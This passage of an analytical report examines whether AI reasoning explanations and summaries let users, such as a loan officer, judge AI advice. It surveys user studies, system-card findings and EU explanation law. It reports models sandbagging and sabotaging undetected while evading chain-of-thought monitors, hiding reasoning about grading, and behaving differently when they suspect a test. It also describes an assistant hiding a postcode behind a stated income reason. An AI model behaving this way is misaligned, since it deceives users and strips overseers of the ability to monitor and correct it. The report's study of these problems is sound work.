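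People who saw arguments on both sides accepted wrong answers least often, at a rate 7 percentage points below the group with no explanation. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of 7. Even the best groups were not very reliable. About 59 per cent of the answers accepted by people who saw both sides were correct, which is below the 67 per cent needed to break even for a user who loses twice as much from a wrong answer as she gains from a right one.

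Participants' opinions were a poor guide to the value of the explanations. In 83 per cent of cases, they said the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57 per cent for the chains of thought. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, so they could not be a record of how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answers.

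When people found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly. Palod and colleagues note that most answers in the second group were wrong. A confused chain of thought may therefore be a useful warning, which a tidy summary could remove.

### Designs that helped

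*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Kim and colleagues (2025), tested how explanations, sources and inconsistencies affect people's reliance on answers to general knowledge questions. Palod and colleagues report that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones.

Sources and inconsistencies probably help for different reasons. A source lets the reader check a claim without trusting the model, as Fok and Weld recommend, but only if the source exists and the reader opens it. Fan and colleagues suggest that software check every figure and citation in an explanation and mark those it can't verify, but they haven't tested the idea.

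A reader can spot an inconsistency without outside knowledge. If the assistant puts the repayments at 45 per cent of income in one sentence and 30 per cent in the next, the officer knows that at least one figure is wrong. But this protects her only when the model's mistakes show up as contradictions. A model that writes better might give the same wrong answer without contradicting itself, and a reader who had learned to look for contradictions would then feel safe.

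Arguments on both sides seem to help people judge answers to engineering problems but to make them worse at judging answers to everyday questions. This may depend on what the reader already knows. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who said they might be able to solve a problem judged 64 per cent of the answers correctly with both arguments and 47 per cent with no explanation. But people who said they already knew the answer judged 62 per cent correctly with both arguments and 80 per cent with no explanation. The second comparison involves few cases, but it fits the results from the everyday questions, where people also knew the answers. An experienced officer might therefore do better to form her own view of a simple application first, and ask for the arguments only when she is unsure.

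Well-placed hedges are less of a burden than the other designs because they add only a few words. However, they require a model whose confidence is reliably higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and a reader who has time to check the hedged answers.

### An hour of questions and a year at work

Participants in these experiments had little to lose. In Palod and colleagues' study, the largest possible bonus was $2, and in Fan and colleagues' study, people only had to say how much they trusted an answer. Fan and colleagues warn that trained professionals, who are accountable for their decisions, may behave differently. Professionals' knowledge should protect them, but they may also have less time for each case.

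The advice was also wrong far more often than useful software would be. Half the answers were wrong in Palod and colleagues' experiment, and three quarters in Fan and colleagues'. Experimenters need frequent mistakes because, if a system is wrong in one case out of 50, 85 per cent of people who see eight answers will see no mistake, and it would take 5,000 judgments to observe 100 responses to mistakes. But an officer who has read 49 sound refusals may read the next one much less carefully than someone who has just seen four wrong answers out of eight.

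An experiment lasting less than an hour also shows little about what people learn. In Fan and colleagues' study, average trust fell from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the 40 questions. Trust was lower after a run of wrong answers that people had detected and higher after a run of answers they had accepted. This pattern could appear even if nobody learned anything, because the researchers counted an answer as detected if the participant gave it a low rating. A suspicious person gives many low ratings in a row, so a run of them would predict another.

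At work, people may learn from the outcomes of their decisions. The loan officer sees outcomes only for the loans she granted, so she could learn to distrust the assistant's approvals while remaining as confident as before in its refusals.

All these experiments also count only wrong answers as mistakes, so they don't test whether people would notice a right answer reached for an unacceptable reason. The officer needs to notice this when the system bases a refusal on a postcode.

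The bank could study both problems over several months. It could randomly assign officers to see the assistant's recommendation alone, with its usual paragraph, or with links to the evidence on the form. It could mix old applications whose outcomes it knows, including some the assistant got wrong, in with the real ones. It could then count how often each group rejected right advice or accepted wrong advice. If it also included pairs of applications that differed only in postcode, it would learn whether any officer noticed that the assistant treated them differently.

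## What systems in use disclose, and what the law asks of them

In such a trial, the bank could show its officers only what its supplier lets it see. Most companies that use a leading language model send requests to the developer's computers and get text back, so the developer decides how much of the model's reasoning outsiders can read. In late 2026, assistants answer questions, often with links to web pages and sometimes with a summary of the reasoning, but developers usually withhold the full chain of thought.

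### Summaries in place of reasoning

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Programmers can request a summary, which a different model writes, and on newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, the reasoning field stays empty unless they do. They also receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they can send back with the next request but can't read. Some models may refuse if a user asks them to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

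OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of the models it hosts, and returns a summary only if the programmer opts in. Google describes its optional summaries as "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". Its Japanese-language guide, *Gemini の思考*, warns that some summaries will be empty or missing. Open-weight models are the exception, because their full reasoning is available. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to work with that reasoning in the company's own open-weight models.

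Developers used to show more of their models' reasoning. According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but customers who wanted the same from the Claude 4 models had to contact their account team. Anthropic says it uses summaries to prevent misuse. OpenAI discards stored reasoning in some situations to prevent distillation, which means training another model on the first one's output. There is also a safety argument for hiding the reasoning. If customers read it, the developer would be tempted to train the model to write reasoning that looks presentable, whether or not it is true.

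A summary gives an influence a second chance to disappear. The chain of thought may leave it out, and if the chain does mention it, the summary may not:

$\text{share of cases the user sees} = \text{share the chain mentions} \times \text{share of mentions the summary keeps}$.

If the chain mentions the postcode in 60 per cent of the refusals that the postcode caused, and the summary keeps half of those mentions, the loan officer learns about the postcode in 30 per cent of those refusals. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a passing remark about a postcode may not seem like a key idea. A summary can also remove the kind of confusion that served as a warning in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

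An example in OpenAI's guide shows how little a summary may explain. Someone asks for the capital of France. In the summary, the model calls the question straightforward, considers adding a hint of the city's charm, and settles on a direct answer. This is mostly about how to word the reply, and it doesn't explain how the model retrieved "Paris". That does no harm when everyone knows the answer, but a summary of a loan refusal could likewise describe how the model chose tactful wording without explaining why the loan was refused.

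Summaries also make independent testing harder. If a researcher plants a hint and the summary doesn't mention it, she can't tell whether the model or the summarizer left it out. She can still change the input and see whether the answer changes, because that test requires no reasoning text. Young and Gema and colleagues avoided the problem with summaries by testing open-weight models, but their results may not apply to the models that most people use.

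### What developers report about their own models

Developers release most major models with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on reasoning faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues noted that the company had no viable dedicated test for this property. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* cautions that the reasoning users can read has "an uncertain degree of accuracy".

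When Anthropic examined the internal activations of Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) during training, it found, in a small share of episodes, reasoning about how the model's work would be graded that never appeared in the text. The company concluded that reading the chain of thought may no longer be enough to monitor its most advanced models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, praises the card's honesty about its limits but argues that some of its verdicts are too confident. One reason is that most of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so they may have agreed only because they shared the same assumptions.

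OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

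OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. The tests therefore show what Astra can do under instruction, but are weaker evidence of how often its reasoning misleads a reader in normal use. Still, if the model omits a reason, the loan officer is worse off even when nobody told the model to hide it.

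The decline also makes some of OpenAI's good results harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulating Astra's use on the coding tasks of OpenAI's own employees. Astra received about 53 per cent fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought. If Astra writes down less that would incriminate it, that could account for some of the drop in flags.

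Tests that count actions avoid this weakness. In one, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of attempts, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't establish how Astra would behave elsewhere. Models may also act differently when they suspect they are being tested. Exame (2026) reports an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected this in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real coding sessions it analyzed.

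Reasoning text can also mislead an automated reviewer, as a UK AI Security Institute test that Exame reported in November 2026 found.

To test Astra's accuracy, OpenAI used conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. It measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the one the user had flagged. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these conversations. But neither measure shows whether users can rely on the model's confidence to decide which answers to check.

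### Reasoning that graders saw by accident

Developers try not to reward or penalize what a model writes in its chain of thought, because the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded several models' chains of thought. During part of their reinforcement learning, the language models that scored their work could also read this reasoning. OpenAI found the problem after building a system to detect it. It gave an early draft of its report to Redwood Research, an outside group that studies AI risk, which wrote *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

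OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little damage. Access to the chains had no easily measurable effect on the scores, and a general measure of how well monitors could read the models stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure.

Redwood Research mostly agrees. Its reviewer estimates that the evidence removes 80 per cent of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. But both checks could have missed a small effect. OpenAI compared graders that saw the chain with graders that didn't. They agreed about as often as two graders that hadn't seen the chain but had slightly different instructions. If those two disagreed 3 per cent of the time, the comparison could easily miss an effect on 1 per cent of the scores.

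The review imagines that a model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1 per cent of the affected episodes, and that graders mark it down only then. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, 1.5 per cent of episodes had an affected grader, so the penalty would fall on

$0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015$

of all episodes, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high.) The model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal, because developers run reinforcement learning on an enormous scale, and the general measure wouldn't register the change. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed something of this kind at around 3 per cent. The correct figure makes the scenario somewhat less worrying than the review suggests, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how much training was involved.

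If graders penalized the few chains that cited a postcode as a reason for refusing a loan, the model could likewise learn to leave the postcode out of its reasoning while still using it to decide.

Anthropic made a similar mistake. Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that it still did not train on the chain of thought. According to Redwood Research, graders then had access to the chains in 8 per cent of the reinforcement learning episodes for three later models, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos. Redwood Research also warns against concentrating only on such accidents. Rewards for good answers can affect the reasoning too, and developers sometimes train new models on the output of old ones, which could pass on any unwanted behaviour. Either effect might matter more than the accident did.

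### Whether the links support the answer

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources helped people resist wrong answers, but that benefit depends on the quality of the links. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers to news questions. ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave the answers, in 14 languages.

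| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| Serious problem with sources | 31% |
| Major problem with accuracy | 20% |

The answers had problems with sources more often than with accuracy. At least 25 per cent of the answers had a significant problem without a major factual error, so an answer can be right and still come with a source that doesn't help the reader confirm it. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mainly because of its sources.

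The 31 per cent combines missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so readers can't tell from it how often a cited page fails to support the claim. The difference matters because readers can see when a source is missing, but a link to the wrong page reassures them unless they open it. The answers also date from 2025, and the developers have since replaced the models that produced them, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of mistake to look for than of how often they occur now.

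Even a good link doesn't show how an assistant reached its answer, because the assistant could have answered from what it learned in training and then found a page that agrees. The reader can rely on the claim if the page supports it, but she would be wrong to conclude that the assistant based its answer on that page.

Sometimes the assistant has not searched at all. OpenAI gave its models questions that would normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final answer failed to mention that the tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. This is a large improvement, but the ratio doesn't show how often Astra still fails, because the two rates could be 50 per cent and 5 per cent, or 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

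### What a refused applicant can demand

The woman the bank refused has a stronger claim to an explanation than the bank's contract with its supplier might suggest. If she lives in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a ruling of February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too poor. The court held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach that result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would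 be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet wanted to protect a trade secret, it had to show the disputed information to the authority or court, which would weigh both sides' interests.

The word "actually" suggests that the stated reasons must be the ones that produced the decision. On this reading, the bank could not comply by passing on the assistant's sentence about income, however sensible it sounds, because the assistant had applied a different principle. The law therefore requires reasons that a language model's self-explanation can't be relied on to provide.

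The court suggested that a company might meet its duty by telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. The ruling doesn't set out a test for whether an explanation is true, but the bank's engineers could check a counterfactual like this even though they can't read the model's reasoning.

A true counterfactual can still leave out an important factor. Suppose that income and postcode had both counted against the applicant, and that changing either would have led to approval. The bank could truthfully tell her that a higher income would have been enough and never mention the postcode. The ruling requires an explanation of the principles applied, so she could argue that this isn't sufficient, but only if she suspected that something was missing.

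The right also covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The refusal might therefore still be covered if an officer approves nearly every recommendation, but probably not if the officer reconsiders each case.

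Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of these mixed cases. It applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and the decision seriously affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

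Its wording is weaker here because it has no equivalent of "actually applied", and the "main elements of the decision" could mean either the officer's reasons or the assistant's. The bank might reply that the assistant recommended a refusal, that the officer reviewed the file, and that income was the main consideration. If the officer sincerely relied on the assistant's paragraph about income, all of this would be true, but the applicant still wouldn't learn about the postcode. A court could read "meaningful" as requiring the reasons behind the recommendation too, but the text is unclear.

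Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the right arguably already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. Until December 2027, the applicant would be safer relying on the GDPR.
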